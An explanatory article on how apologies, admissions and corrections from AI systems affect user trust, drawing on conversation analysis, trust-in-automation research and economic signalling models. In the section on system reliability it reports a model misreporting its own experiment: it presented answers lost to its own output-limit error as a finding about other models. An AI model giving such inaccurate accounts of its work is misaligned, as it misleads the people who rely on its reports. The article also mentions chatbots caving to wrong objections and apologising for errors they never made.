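# How apologies and admissions of error affect trust in unreliable AI systems

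## What repair, trust and calibrated trust mean

AI assistants, robots and chatbots make mistakes, and many respond as people do, by apologizing, admitting the error, explaining it or promising to do better. Researchers in psychology, linguistics and human-computer interaction study how these responses affect people. Much of this research is about whether trust recovers after a failure. Whether it should recover is a separate question, because a person who goes back to trusting an unreliable system may end up worse off than one who gave up on it.

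An invented exchange illustrates the terms. A traveller on an island asks an AI assistant when the last ferry leaves on Sunday, and the assistant answers 18:40. She remembers a different time from a board at the pier and asks whether 18:40 comes from the summer timetable. It does, and the assistant replies that it is very sorry, that it read the wrong timetable, that it will check the season from now on, and that the last ferry leaves at 17:15. She then asks about the last bus from the mainland harbour to the railway station. The assistant says 20:10, which is again from the summer timetable. The apology has reassured her, so she does not check. She has supper at the harbour and misses the bus.

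### Repair in conversation

Conversational repair is how people deal with problems of speaking, hearing, understanding or accuracy in a conversation. The idea comes from the study of recorded everyday talk. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses the word "repair" rather than "correction" because repair does not depend on error. A speaker who breaks off to search for a schoolmate's name is repairing her sentence, though she has said nothing false. Obvious errors also often pass without comment. In one example, a cosmetics seller mixes up her singulars and plurals, and the customer murmurs agreement.

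A repair has parts. The trouble source is the bit of talk that needs attention, in this case "18:40". Initiation is the signal that something may be wrong, such as the traveller's question about the timetable. Completion is where the attempt ends, usually in a solution and sometimes in failure. The person who initiates a repair need not be the one who completes it, which gives four types. Schegloff and colleagues call whoever produced the trouble source "self" and anyone else "other", and their recordings contain examples of each:

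- Self-initiated self-repair: a speaker mentions people who were going "this year", then says she means this quarter.
- Other-initiated self-repair: Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?", and Dan answers "Well he was."
- Self-initiated other-repair: a speaker cannot think of a Mr Watson's or Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- Other-initiated other-repair: a speaker says his group was just playing around, the listener offers "fooling around", and he accepts it.

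The ferry exchange was an other-initiated self-repair, because the traveller raised the doubt and the assistant supplied the right time. It was therefore also a self-correction, which happens whenever the party that made an error replaces the wrong answer with a right one, no matter who noticed the error first.

In conversation, people correct themselves much more often than others correct them. Schegloff and colleagues trace this to the speaker getting the first chances to make a repair, during the turn and in the short gap after it. They call this ordering a "preference" for self-correction, but make no claim about what speakers want. Listeners rarely interrupt to start a repair, and they often let the gap run a little longer. When they do step in, they tend to point out the trouble with a "Huh?" or a "Who?" and let the speaker fix it, even if they know the answer. In one recording of three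 children playing water tag, Steven is counting and says "eleven" instead of "seven". Susan queries it, and he repeats the mistake. He says "seven" only after Nancy asks "Eleven?", though either girl could have said it for him. People rarely correct someone else outright, and when they do, they often soften it with "I think", since the correction is easily heard as disagreement. Adults talking to children seem to be an exception.

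An assistant that fails to notice its own error misses the speaker's early chances to correct it, and repair then depends on the user, who may not start one. According to research that Abbaschian (2026) reviews in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, people in conversation start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes, but they do it less often when they know that the other party is artificial. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Mm, Wat?* that conversational agents also struggled to recognise when a user was signalling trouble with what the agent had said, although they could ask the user to repeat something.

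Trust repair, by contrast, is an attempt to restore trust after a failure has lowered it. One short sentence can attempt both kinds of repair. In another of the 1977 recordings, Ken mentions a waiter, Al asks "Waiter?", and Ken answers "Waitress, sorry." The word "waitress" corrects Al's understanding, while "sorry" shows consideration for him. Either could come alone. The assistant could have said only "17:15", and the traveller would still have caught her ferry. If it had apologised without giving a time, she would not have known when the ferry left. Because it did both, the correct time made the accompanying promise somewhat more credible, though the promise turned out to be worthless.

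### The moves a system can make after a failure

A repair move is a single thing a system says or does after it fails. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) offers a framework for sorting these moves, drawn from research on human apologies and a review of AI studies published between 2020 and 2023. It describes an apology by five elements. In the ferry case, the offender is the assistant, the recipient is the traveller, the offence is the wrong time, the interaction is what the assistant says and does about it, and the outcome is whatever changes as a result.

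They further divide the interaction into twelve components. Nine are usually explicit: a cue such as "sorry", responsibility, affirmation (showing awareness of what went wrong and whom it affected), explanation, moral admission, regret, reform, repair, and a petition for forgiveness. The other three are usually implicit: dialogue with the injured party, engagement with their feelings, and demonstration (carrying out what one has promised). Most real apologies contain only some of these. Six moves recur in research on trust repair, and most have a counterpart among the twelve.

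| Move | Example | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry about the ferry time." | Cue, often with regret |
| Acknowledgment | "The time I gave you was wrong." | Affirmation, responsibility |
| Explanation | "I read the summer timetable." | Explanation |
| Promise | "I will check the season from now on." | Reform |
| Denial | "I did not make a mistake." | None |
| Correction | "The last ferry leaves at 17:15." | Repair |

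Denial has no counterpart because it rejects the blame that an apology accepts. An acknowledgment states that an error was made. It may also include contrition, which is an expression of regret ("I feel awful about this"), but a plain acknowledgment does not. The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. Harland and colleagues concede that they could not find a precise account of what counts as regret in an apology, so two experiments that both test "an apology" may be testing different sentences.

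Explanations also place the cause of an error inside or outside the system. "I read the wrong timetable" is an internal attribution, and "The ferry company has not updated its website" is an external one. The kind of failure matters as well. Misreading a timetable is a competence failure, a failure of ability. Claiming to have checked the winter timetable without having done so would be an integrity failure, a failure of honesty or principle. A system can also cave, which means it "corrects" a right answer simply because the user objected, without any new evidence. Researchers test language models for caving separately.

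To isolate the effect of a repair move, experimenters compare it with a no-repair condition, in which the system fails and says nothing about it. They should then look for the outcome they care about. Harland and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An affective outcome is comfort for the recipient. A regulatory outcome concerns the offender's standing, since apologising shows that the offender accepts the standard it broke. An informative outcome is knowledge of what went wrong and what to expect next, which the recipient can use to adjust their trust. The traveller got a good deal of comfort and one useful fact, that the assistant confuses seasons, but the promise then encouraged her to disregard that fact.

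### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of this research takes its idea of trust from the study of autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. If the traveller had had the printed winter timetable, she would not have needed to trust anyone about the ferry.

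Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or continuing to use it. Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to actions if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a traveller with no other source of bus times may follow advice she has little trust in. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. The questionnaires also vary, because another widely used definition treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

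Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capability. Their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost whatever benefit the controllers could have brought.

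Two further properties of trust matter for systems that do many things. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Trust has poor resolution if someone trusts a system that is right 95% of the time only slightly more than one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity is whether trust depends on the particular function and moment. The assistant in the example might translate menus very well and still be poor at timetables. The sensible response to its first error was to trust it less on anything seasonal and about as much as before on menus.

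Lee and See also divide the information on which trust rests into three kinds: performance (what the system has done and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These categories can be used to examine individual repair moves. "I read the summer timetable" is process information, and it would have let the traveller predict the bus error. "I'm so sorry" contains no information about timetables, though it may still change how she feels about asking again.

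### When a repair is appropriate

A repair is appropriate if it leaves trust closer to the system's real reliability at the task, whether that means more trust or less. Let *R* be the share of questions of some kind that the system answers correctly, and *T* the share that the user expects it to answer correctly. The user's miscalibration is |*T* − *R*|. A repair is appropriate if it makes this miscalibration smaller than it would have been if the system had said nothing.

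Suppose the assistant gets 60% of timetable questions right, and the ferry mistake has cut the traveller's expectation from 90% to 50%. An apology that brings her back to 90% fully restores her trust but triples her miscalibration, from 10 points to 30. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the same apology would be a good one, since it would shrink the gap from 45 points to 5. A response can also improve calibration by lowering trust. If she had ignored the first error and still expected 90% from the 60% system, a plain statement that the assistant often mixes up seasonal timetables might have brought her down to 65%, and she would probably have checked the bus.

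The test is hard to apply. Many experiments record trust on a rating scale, and nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is too much for a system that is right 60% of the time. Reliance is easier to judge when researchers know which answers were correct, because they can count how often people follow good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have not settled on a single measure. To apply the test, they also need to know *R*, which is easy when they have programmed the failures themselves but much harder for a commercial chatbot.

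The limited figures available suggest that *R* is high in places but well short of perfect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. In the terms above, this was an external attribution of an internal error, and a reader who believed the write-up would have had no reason to start a repair.

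Chatbots also get everyday questions wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a study of seven chatbots on questions about how and when to vote. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures are second-hand, and OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, so no single level of trust in chatbots could be calibrated to both.

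The kinds of errors that the most capable models make are changing. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 rebuild a famously hard 1941 literature course as a website. He found no major factual errors in the result (Mollick, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). But the first version was joyless, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without considering what the course's own teacher, W. H. Auden, had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had noticed none of them itself, so the user had to start every repair.

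## Why an apology might restore trust, and when it should

The traveller in the ferry example stopped checking after the assistant apologised. Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why an apology would have that effect. Most of these explanations are about apologies from people or companies, and researchers disagree about which apologies should work. But whether she had good reason to stop depends on what kind of system tends to apologise, and on whether anything about this one had changed.

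### What people take the cause to be

Attribution theory concerns how people explain events. In *The Role of Causal Attribution Dimensions in Trust Repair*, Tomlinson and Mayer (2009) apply psychologist Bernard Weiner's version of the theory to broken trust. They propose that someone who has been let down considers whether the cause lay within the other party or outside it, whether the other party could have controlled it, and whether it is likely to last. They use these judgments to explain when trust needs repair and what the offender can do to repair it.

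Of these, whether the cause will last is the most useful for predicting the next answer. According to a psychology textbook, Macmillan's *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, people who attribute an event to a stable cause expect the same result in similar situations, while people who attribute it to a passing cause do not. The textbook's example is a 1975 study by Carol Dweck of children who had done badly at mathematics. Boys tended to blame a lack of effort or a bad teacher, and girls a lack of ability. Effort can change within a week, but a child who blames her ability has reason to expect the next test to go badly too.

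An apology should therefore restore trust if it makes the cause of the error seem temporary. In *A cognitive process model of trust repair*, Tomlinson, Nelson and Langlinais (2021) ran two experiments that supported a sequence of this kind for extensive apologies, compensation, and changes in how the offender operates. If that is right, an assistant should regain more trust by saying "I misread the timetable this once" than by saying "I often confuse the seasons".

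However, an explanation can reduce blame without making future errors less likely. If the assistant had said that the ferry company never updates its website, it would have escaped most of the blame, but the traveller would have had just as much reason to check the next time. The theory also concerns what people believe about a cause, and those beliefs may be wrong. The bus error showed that the assistant's confusion over seasons was lasting, whatever its apology had implied.

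With AI, it is not obvious which causes of a failure count as internal. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, point out that people blame AI systems for harms that trace back to designers or to the institutions that deployed them. Some of this blame comes from people who cannot see how a system works and assume a hidden flaw in the algorithm. They are attributing the harm to an internal and probably stable cause, and a bare apology gives them no reason to revise that view.

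### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

People treat a failure of honesty as more revealing than a failure of ability. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) start from this asymmetry, which earlier psychologists had found, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. A skilled person can have a bad day, but an unskilled one can rarely perform well, so observers learn more about ability from one success than from one failure. They learn more about honesty from one dishonest act than from one honest act, because dishonest people also behave honestly when it pays or when someone is watching. Someone who embezzles once may therefore be regarded as an embezzler for years.

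An apology confirms guilt, which lowers trust, but it also signals an intention to do better, which raises it. Kim and colleagues reasoned that after a competence failure, confirming guilt should do little harm and the intention to improve should help a lot, so apologising should restore more trust than denying. After an integrity failure, they expected denying to work better, because confirmed guilt does serious damage and promises of honesty are hard to believe.

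They tested this on 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a video of a job interview in which the recruiter tells the candidate that, according to people at her old firm, she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax code well enough, and in the other she had done it on purpose. She then either takes responsibility, apologises and says it will not happen again, or denies it and blames office politics. The students rated her on seven-point scales, with these average results:

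| Allegation | Her response | Perceived competence | Perceived integrity | Likelihood of hiring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the tax code | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Did not know the tax code | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

The prediction held for perceived integrity and for hiring, but her response hardly affected perceived competence. Students who heard her apologise for not knowing the tax code thought she was more honest than those who heard her deny the accusation, but they did not think she knew the code any better. After a competence failure, apology and denial also had nearly the same effect on how much risk students would take on her and how much responsibility they would give her. This matters for AI advisers because most of the errors in question are failures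 of competence, and a user deciding whether to check a bus time needs to know how competent the adviser is.

A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling from the state accountancy board that either cleared the candidate or confirmed the charge. This is closer to a chatbot user's situation, since the user can often look up the right answer. When the board confirmed that she had not known the tax code, the likelihood of hiring her was 4.21 if she had apologised and 2.85 if she had denied the charge. Some of that gap must be due to the students knowing that she had lied.

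After a confirmed integrity failure, though, the candidate was rated about the same on integrity whether she falsely denied it or apologised (2.72 against 2.63), but she was rated lower on hiring if she denied it (2.82 against 4.07). Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise false denials so little, and suggest that managers should reward honesty more. These results suggest that tuning an assistant only to keep its integrity ratings high would do little to discourage it from denying that it had invented a source.

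Neither experiment included a candidate who gave no response. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, came closer by adding a candidate who declines to confirm or deny the allegation. They ran the interview with 102 graduate business students, then a different scenario with 241 undergraduates in Singapore. In the second scenario, a chief executive asks his staff to take a pay cut and promises to take one himself, but is then reported to have received the money anyway. When the reason was that he had misunderstood his own contract, his perceived integrity was 4.70 after an apology, 3.99 after a denial and 3.60 after a refusal to comment. His perceived competence was 4.17, 4.18 and 4.14. Again, the apology improved his perceived integrity but made little difference to his perceived competence.

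How well an apology restores trust also depends on whether the person blames themselves or circumstances. In *When More Blame is Better than Less* (Kim, Dirks and colleagues, 2006), 189 students judged the same sort of accountant. She regained more trust by blaming herself after a competence failure, but by blaming circumstances after an integrity failure.

The advice to deny integrity failures is less well supported than the advice to admit incompetence. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, an experiment with 368 people, compared an organisation's possible responses to an ethical failure. An apology gained trust relative to a refusal or an excuse because people found it more credible, but another effect of the apology worked against that gain. In all of these studies, people judged an offender they had no history with, soon after a single failure. Researchers have since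 tested the distinction between competence and integrity failures with robots, and the choice between blaming internal and external causes with AI advice.

### Whether human rules apply to machines

The case for expecting the same results with machines rests on a view called "computers are social actors". As Harland and colleagues summarise it, people unknowingly apply much the same social scripts to technology as to each other. If so, an assistant should benefit from apologising for a competence failure, as the accountant did, and be harmed by apologising for a fabricated source, as she was. They also mention one early study in which a robot recovered its likeability well but its perceived intelligence only to a limited extent, which resembles the pattern in the table above.

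The rival view is that people expect a machine to behave consistently and to be unable to change itself. Under that assumption, Kim and colleagues' reasoning leads to the opposite prediction. People forgive one poor performance by a competent person because she may have been tired or careless. A calculator doesn't get tired, so if it gets a sum wrong, it must be faulty. On this view, a competence failure in a machine should damage trust as much as an integrity failure in a person, an admission should make the flaw look permanent, and an external excuse should work better than taking the blame. An experiment could test the two views by comparing "I misread the timetable" with "the timetable I was given was out of date".

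Direct comparisons of trust in people and in machines do not settle whether the social view or the rival view is right. *The dynamics of trust* describes two simulations of an industrial process in which operators handed tasks either to automation or to a human partner. In the first simulation, trust was related to delegation in the same way for both, but the relationship was weaker with the human partner. The similar pattern supports the social view, while the difference in strength supports the rival view.

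Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, warn that findings about trust between people may not transfer directly to AI. But the contrast they draw fits poorly with the rival view. Trust between people is often fragile at first and can collapse after a serious violation, while participants in one automation study kept relying on an engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. They add that older machines tended to fail in ways users could diagnose, whereas users often can't diagnose the failures of modern AI.

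The expectation that a machine stays the same also fits current assistants poorly. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and its developer can replace it overnight. Users will read too much into one error if they think of the assistant as a calculator, and may read too little into it if they think of the assistant as a contrite colleague. Neither comparison helps them judge how strong an apology is as evidence.

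### An apology as a signal

Economists treat an apology as a signal. In *Apologies as Signals*, Ho (2012) modelled one party using an apology as a clue to how good the other is. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) applied this theory to companies and their customers in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*. In their model, a firm is either good or bad, and what the customer gets depends on both the type of firm and luck, such as traffic. A bad outcome therefore suggests that the firm is bad but does not prove it. The firm then apologises or stays silent, and the customer updates her belief about the firm and decides whether to stay. The apology helps only if good firms are more likely to give it than bad ones.

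The arithmetic is easy to do for an AI system. Suppose a system is either good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right 60% of the time, and that a new user thinks the two equally likely. She should expect 75% of its answers to be right. Then it makes an error. A good system errs on 10% of questions and a poor one on 40%, so an error is four times as likely to come from a poor system. The chance that this one is good is now

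(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%,

and the expected accuracy is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

How an apology should change these figures depends on which systems apologise. If every system apologises after every complaint, an apology doesn't help distinguish good systems from poor ones, and the figures stay the same. If 80% of good systems apologise and only 20% of poor ones do, a good system is four times as likely to apologise as a poor one, which exactly cancels the effect of the error on the figures.

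| What the user has seen | Chance that the system is good | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 75% |
| One error | 20% | 66% |
| One error and an apology that all systems give | 20% | 66% |
| One error and an apology that 80% of good and 20% of poor systems give | 50% | 75% |
| One error and silence, where 80% of good and 20% of poor systems would have apologised | 6% | 62% |
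| Two errors, each with an apology that all systems give | 6% | 62% |

If apologies are informative, then silence is too, and the fifth row shows that in this example silence is as bad as a second error. Across all systems that have just made an error, the average chance that a system is good stays at 20%, because it rises to 50% for users who receive an apology and falls to 6% for those who don't. A well-informed user's trust therefore cannot rise after an apology unless it would have fallen after silence. When an experiment finds more trust after an apology than in a no-repair condition, part of the difference may be trust lost because the system said nothing.

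A user who mistakes the empty apology for the informative one will expect 75% accuracy from a group of systems that are right 66% of the time. People may well make this mistake with chatbots, because they learned what an apology means from other people, who do not apologise automatically. Even the informative apology misleads some users. One in five poor systems gives it, and a user of such a system will expect 75% accuracy from something that is right 60% of the time, even though she has reasoned correctly.

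Repeating an apology also weakens it as a signal. If a system apologises because of how its developer trained it, the second apology comes from the same training as the first and adds no information. A user who found the first one informative should be back at 20% after the second error, however strongly the system apologises.

In the model that Halperin and colleagues use, good firms apologise more than bad ones if apologising is easier for them, if they have more to gain from keeping the customer, or if they fail in different situations. The first two conditions are doubtful for a chatbot's words, since a poor system can generate "I apologise for the confusion" as easily as a good one. Selective apologies are a more promising source of information. A system that apologises when it was wrong, and keeps its answer when the user objects to a correct one, has shown that it can tell the difference,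 which is hard to fake. Researchers can measure whether language models do this.

Halperin and colleagues tested the theory on 1.5 million Uber riders in the United States in 2017, when three of the four researchers worked for the company. A trip counted as late if it was roughly among the worst 5% in its city. An hour later, the rider got one of several emails, with or without a $5 coupon, or nothing. Apologies without a coupon had little effect on spending. Riders who received only a basic apology spent $45.86 over the next week, against $45.42 for those who received nothing, and the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for the riders' histories. By 84 days, the combined effect of the apologies without a coupon was slightly negative. In most versions, coupons raised first-week spending by 1% to 2%, even after subtracting their cost.

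Repeated apologies could do harm. Among riders who had three late trips, those who got a third apology with a coupon spent less than those who got only two. Halperin and colleagues think an apology works as a promise of better service, so a further failure looks worse than it would have otherwise. Only about 30% of the emails were opened, which makes it hard to conclude much about the wording. The experiment also measured riders' spending but not whether their later trips were more punctual, so a coupon that brought riders back to a service that kept running late would count as a success.

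### Evidence that a system is good and evidence that it has changed

In the example above, the system is either good or poor throughout, and the apology only helps the user guess which. Adding a promise to the apology means also claiming that the system will behave differently from now on. Harland and colleagues describe an informative apology as aligning the recipient's expectations with the offender's behaviour, and a promise of reform as changing the behaviour to meet those expectations.

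The two kinds of evidence can support quite different levels of trust. Suppose that after one error the developer finds and repairs a fault, and that the repair turns half of all poor systems into good ones. The chance that the system is good rises from 20% to 60%, and its expected accuracy rises from 66% to 78%. That is higher than before the error, so users would be right to trust the system more than they did then. If the developer had only added "I will be more careful" to the system's replies, its expected accuracy would still be 66%.

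Good evidence that a chatbot has changed would be an updated version with test results on the kind of question it got wrong, or a visible change of procedure, such as starting to quote the dates printed on each timetable. A promise is weaker evidence because a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, do not normally change during a conversation. An apology and a correction stay in the text that the model works from, so they may well improve its next few answers, but a new conversation may start without them, and the model may then repeat the error.

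A run of good answers is the most direct evidence, and it works for either question. In the example, each correct answer multiplies the odds that the system is good by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%). After one error, three correct answers bring the chance that the system is good back up to 46%, and four bring it to 56%, slightly higher than the informative apology did. The user doesn't have to guess why the system apologised, but does have to know that the answers were correct, so a traveller who stops checking doesn't get this evidence.

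An apology can also be specific about where the system is weak. Halperin and colleagues consider a "status apology", in which a firm admits to being bad at one kind of job. A customer who hears it after a late airport trip should take fewer airport trips with that firm and more trips elsewhere. They looked for this pattern in airport, rush-hour, weekend and rainy-day trips and did not find it. The apology emails may have been too vague, since the firm never admitted in them to being bad at airport trips. An admission that the assistant mixes up seasonal timetables would be much more specific.

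### The relational work of an apology

When a friend arrives an hour late and says sorry, the person who waited wants what Harland and colleagues call affective and regulatory outcomes, in this case some comfort and a sign that the friend thinks punctuality matters. She does not usually change her estimate of the friend's reliability. A theory that treats apologies only as evidence therefore cannot explain why people want them from those whose faults they already know well.

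The objection is right about people, and evidence suggests it matters even among strangers. Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) observe that anonymous people who are known to have breached someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies that require little sacrifice, which is puzzling if only signals that require real sacrifice should work. Halperin and colleagues cite another study, of an auction website, where an apology was more effective than money at getting unhappy customers to change their rating of a seller. They suggest this may be because customers give up almost nothing by changing a rating, and because the offer of money may have looked like a bribe.

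Repairing the relationship with the user is a reason for designers to make a system apologise, but it is no evidence that the system will make fewer errors. The traveller can accept the apology, feel better and still estimate the assistant's accuracy at 66%. The apology becomes a problem when feeling better leads the user to rely on the assistant more, because an apology can keep people using a poor system as easily as a good one.

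The relational and informational accounts overlap when people will deal with each other again. An apology then creates an obligation, and the offender is penalised for breaking it. Halperin and colleagues model this as a bargain in which the customer forgives the first failure but will leave after the second. A bad firm would rather not apologise on those terms, so even a purely verbal apology is evidence that the firm is good. The bargain depends on the customer noticing the second failure. Uber riders could hardly miss a late arrival, but an AI assistant's wrong answer often looks like a right one, and a user reassured by the first apology is less likely to check.

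## Whether a machine's apology can be a real one

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot cannot take on the obligation an apology creates, so its apologies are never more than a formality. In one example, a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that a wrong answer from a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was, and that the user's trust was important to it. It also asked what the topic had been.

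### The argument

Magnus and colleagues call a perfunctory apology "rote". Their model is the recorded message in which a bank apologises to callers for the delay, which might as well be music. Their case that chatbots cannot do better has four main steps:

1. To apologise seriously is to do something to another person, which takes more than reporting a fact.
2. Doing it requires first-person attitudes, such as the belief that "I" was wrong, and chatbots have none.
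3. It also requires moral agency. Both parties must recognise each other as accountable, and the one apologising must be able to change on purpose. Chatbots cannot do this.
4. Users gain nothing by pretending that a chatbot apologises, although they may gain something by pretending that it makes assertions.

The philosopher Nick Smith uses the term "categorical apology" for the weightiest and most formal kind, at the opposite extreme from the rote apology. He lists twelve features, which fall roughly into four groups. The ferry assistant's apology has few of these features.

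| Group | What a categorical apology requires | The ferry apology |
|---|---|---|
| The record | It states the facts, names the actual harm and identifies the principle that makes it wrong | It names the timetable error and nothing else |
| The parties | The responsible party accepts blame, reaches the victim, treats her as a moral agent and shares her principles | It reaches her, but the assistant's ability to accept blame is in dispute |
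| The apologiser's mind | Unconditional regret, the right intentions and fitting emotions | Words of regret |
| The future | A commitment to reform and make amends, which the apologiser then keeps | A promise, followed by the same error |

Smith treats the list as a benchmark, and many good human apologies lack some of the features. Magnus and colleagues therefore accept that falling short of the benchmark shows only that chatbots do not give the weightiest apologies. Their claim that chatbots cannot give real apologies depends on the arguments about agency.

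### Language and the first person

An apology is what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a performative, an utterance that does something when the right person makes it in the right circumstances. A call in a baseball game, for example, settles a play only if the umpire makes it. Helmreich notes a related puzzle in *The Apologetic Stance*: an apology can matter a great deal even to a victim who already knows everything it conveys. A chatbot that could report its errors accurately might therefore still be unable to apologise for them.

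Magnus and colleagues add that a chatbot cannot mean "I" in the way an apology requires. A person who hears someone else say "I am angry" understands that "I" refers to the speaker, not to herself. They argue that a chatbot produces "I was wrong" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, and that echoing those sentences does not give it beliefs about itself.

The comparison with the umpire doesn't fully support their argument. An umpire's call counts because of his position, even if he feels nothing about it. People also accept or reject apologies from companies without first deciding whether a company has feelings. If an apology depends on standing, the chatbot's problem is that it has none. Its developer could partly change this by treating the chatbot's apologies as the company's own and paying for the missed bus, but the developer would then be the one apologising.

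Belief-like states would help with the other half of the argument. Magnus and colleagues cite two philosophers, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Magnus and colleagues are doubtful, but they intend their point about the first person to hold either way. That point seems to depend on whether a system can keep track of which errors were its own. In the ferry exchange, the assistant had to attribute "18:40" to itself, not the traveller, and the text of the conversation was enough for that. Philosophers could argue about whether this would be a true first-person belief or only an accurate belief about "the assistant", but the traveller would get the same information either way.

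AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT apologised for advice it had never given about hiring a giraffe. This failure counts against that chatbot, but it doesn't show that no machine could do better. Magnus and colleagues' dated examples come from 2023 and 2024.

### Memory and moral agency

Accepting an apology means treating the other party as accountable and able to make credible commitments. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots lack the intentions this requires. They add that even chatbots with intentions would lack the plans and long-term relationships that moral agency requires, since many lose the whole exchange when the user closes the window. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, even when the complaint is unjustified. A person who did that might only want to smooth things over, and her apologies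 would mean little.

The weakest of these reasons is that the assistant loses the exchange, because that depends on a product setting. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge that better versions can draw on earlier conversations, though free ones could not when they wrote and some users turn the feature off. An assistant that saved a note to check the season, and read it before answering about the bus, would have kept its promise in the sense the traveller cares about. Magnus and colleagues reply that better performance later would not indicate a change of heart or a decision. That is a fair point if she is wondering whether to forgive the assistant, but it matters much less if she is wondering whether to check the bus time.

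The habit of apologising for everything is a more serious problem, and it is not clear that memory would fix it. This claim is also the easiest of these to test.

### What a pretend apology could tell a user

Philosophers who deny that chatbots assert anything still have to explain how people learn from them. Fintan Mallory proposes that users engage in a kind of make-believe, and Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument. Some make-believe is about the imagined thing. A child who pretends a couch is a fire truck is interested in the fire truck, and could use a bathtub instead of the couch. Other make-believe is a way of dealing with the real world. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is using an imaginary hunter to point out real stars.

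Pretending that a chatbot makes assertions can be useful, just as picturing Orion as a hunter helps people find real stars. A traveller who treats the assistant as if it had told her that the ferry leaves at 17:15 forms a belief about the ferry. If she pretends that the assistant is sorry, she learns only about the imaginary speaker.

Magnus and colleagues concede that if a chatbot apologised more profusely for graver mistakes, and refused to apologise when it had made none, users could learn from its apologies how serious the situation was. They add that a better chatbot might signal credibly that it will avoid similar errors, or might discourage people from relying on it where it is unreliable. They think the benefits of elaborate apologies could outweigh the risk of misleading people, depending on how the technology develops, though they still would not count these as real apologies. Their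 reason for calling the pretence useless therefore depends on how particular chatbots behave, which researchers can check model by model.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, provide some evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. They told a model how the last round had gone, let it and a copy of itself decide whether to apologise, showed each player the other's message, and asked both for their next move. They collected 8,640 records of these games from four models. The table shows how often each model apologised after betraying a cooperative partner and after being betrayed, and how often a model that had apologised for its own betrayal went on to cooperate.

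| Model | Apology rate after betraying, minus rate after being betrayed | Cooperated after apologising for a betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +97 points | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | +95 points | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +14 points | 73% |
| Mistral Large 3 | −11 points | 48% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 rarely apologised when they had done nothing wrong. Mistral apologised slightly more often as the victim than as the betrayer. Its apologies could even be a sign of less cooperation. After rounds in which both players had defected, it cooperated in 49% of the games in which it apologised and 94% of those in which it did not. When it gave "repair trust" as its reason after a betrayal, both players defected in about half of the games. Claude's apologies were more informative, since after a betrayal it cooperated only 41% of the time if it had not apologised. Gemini and GPT-5.5 apologised after nearly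 all their betrayals, so there are too few cases without an apology to show whether their apologies predicted what they did next.

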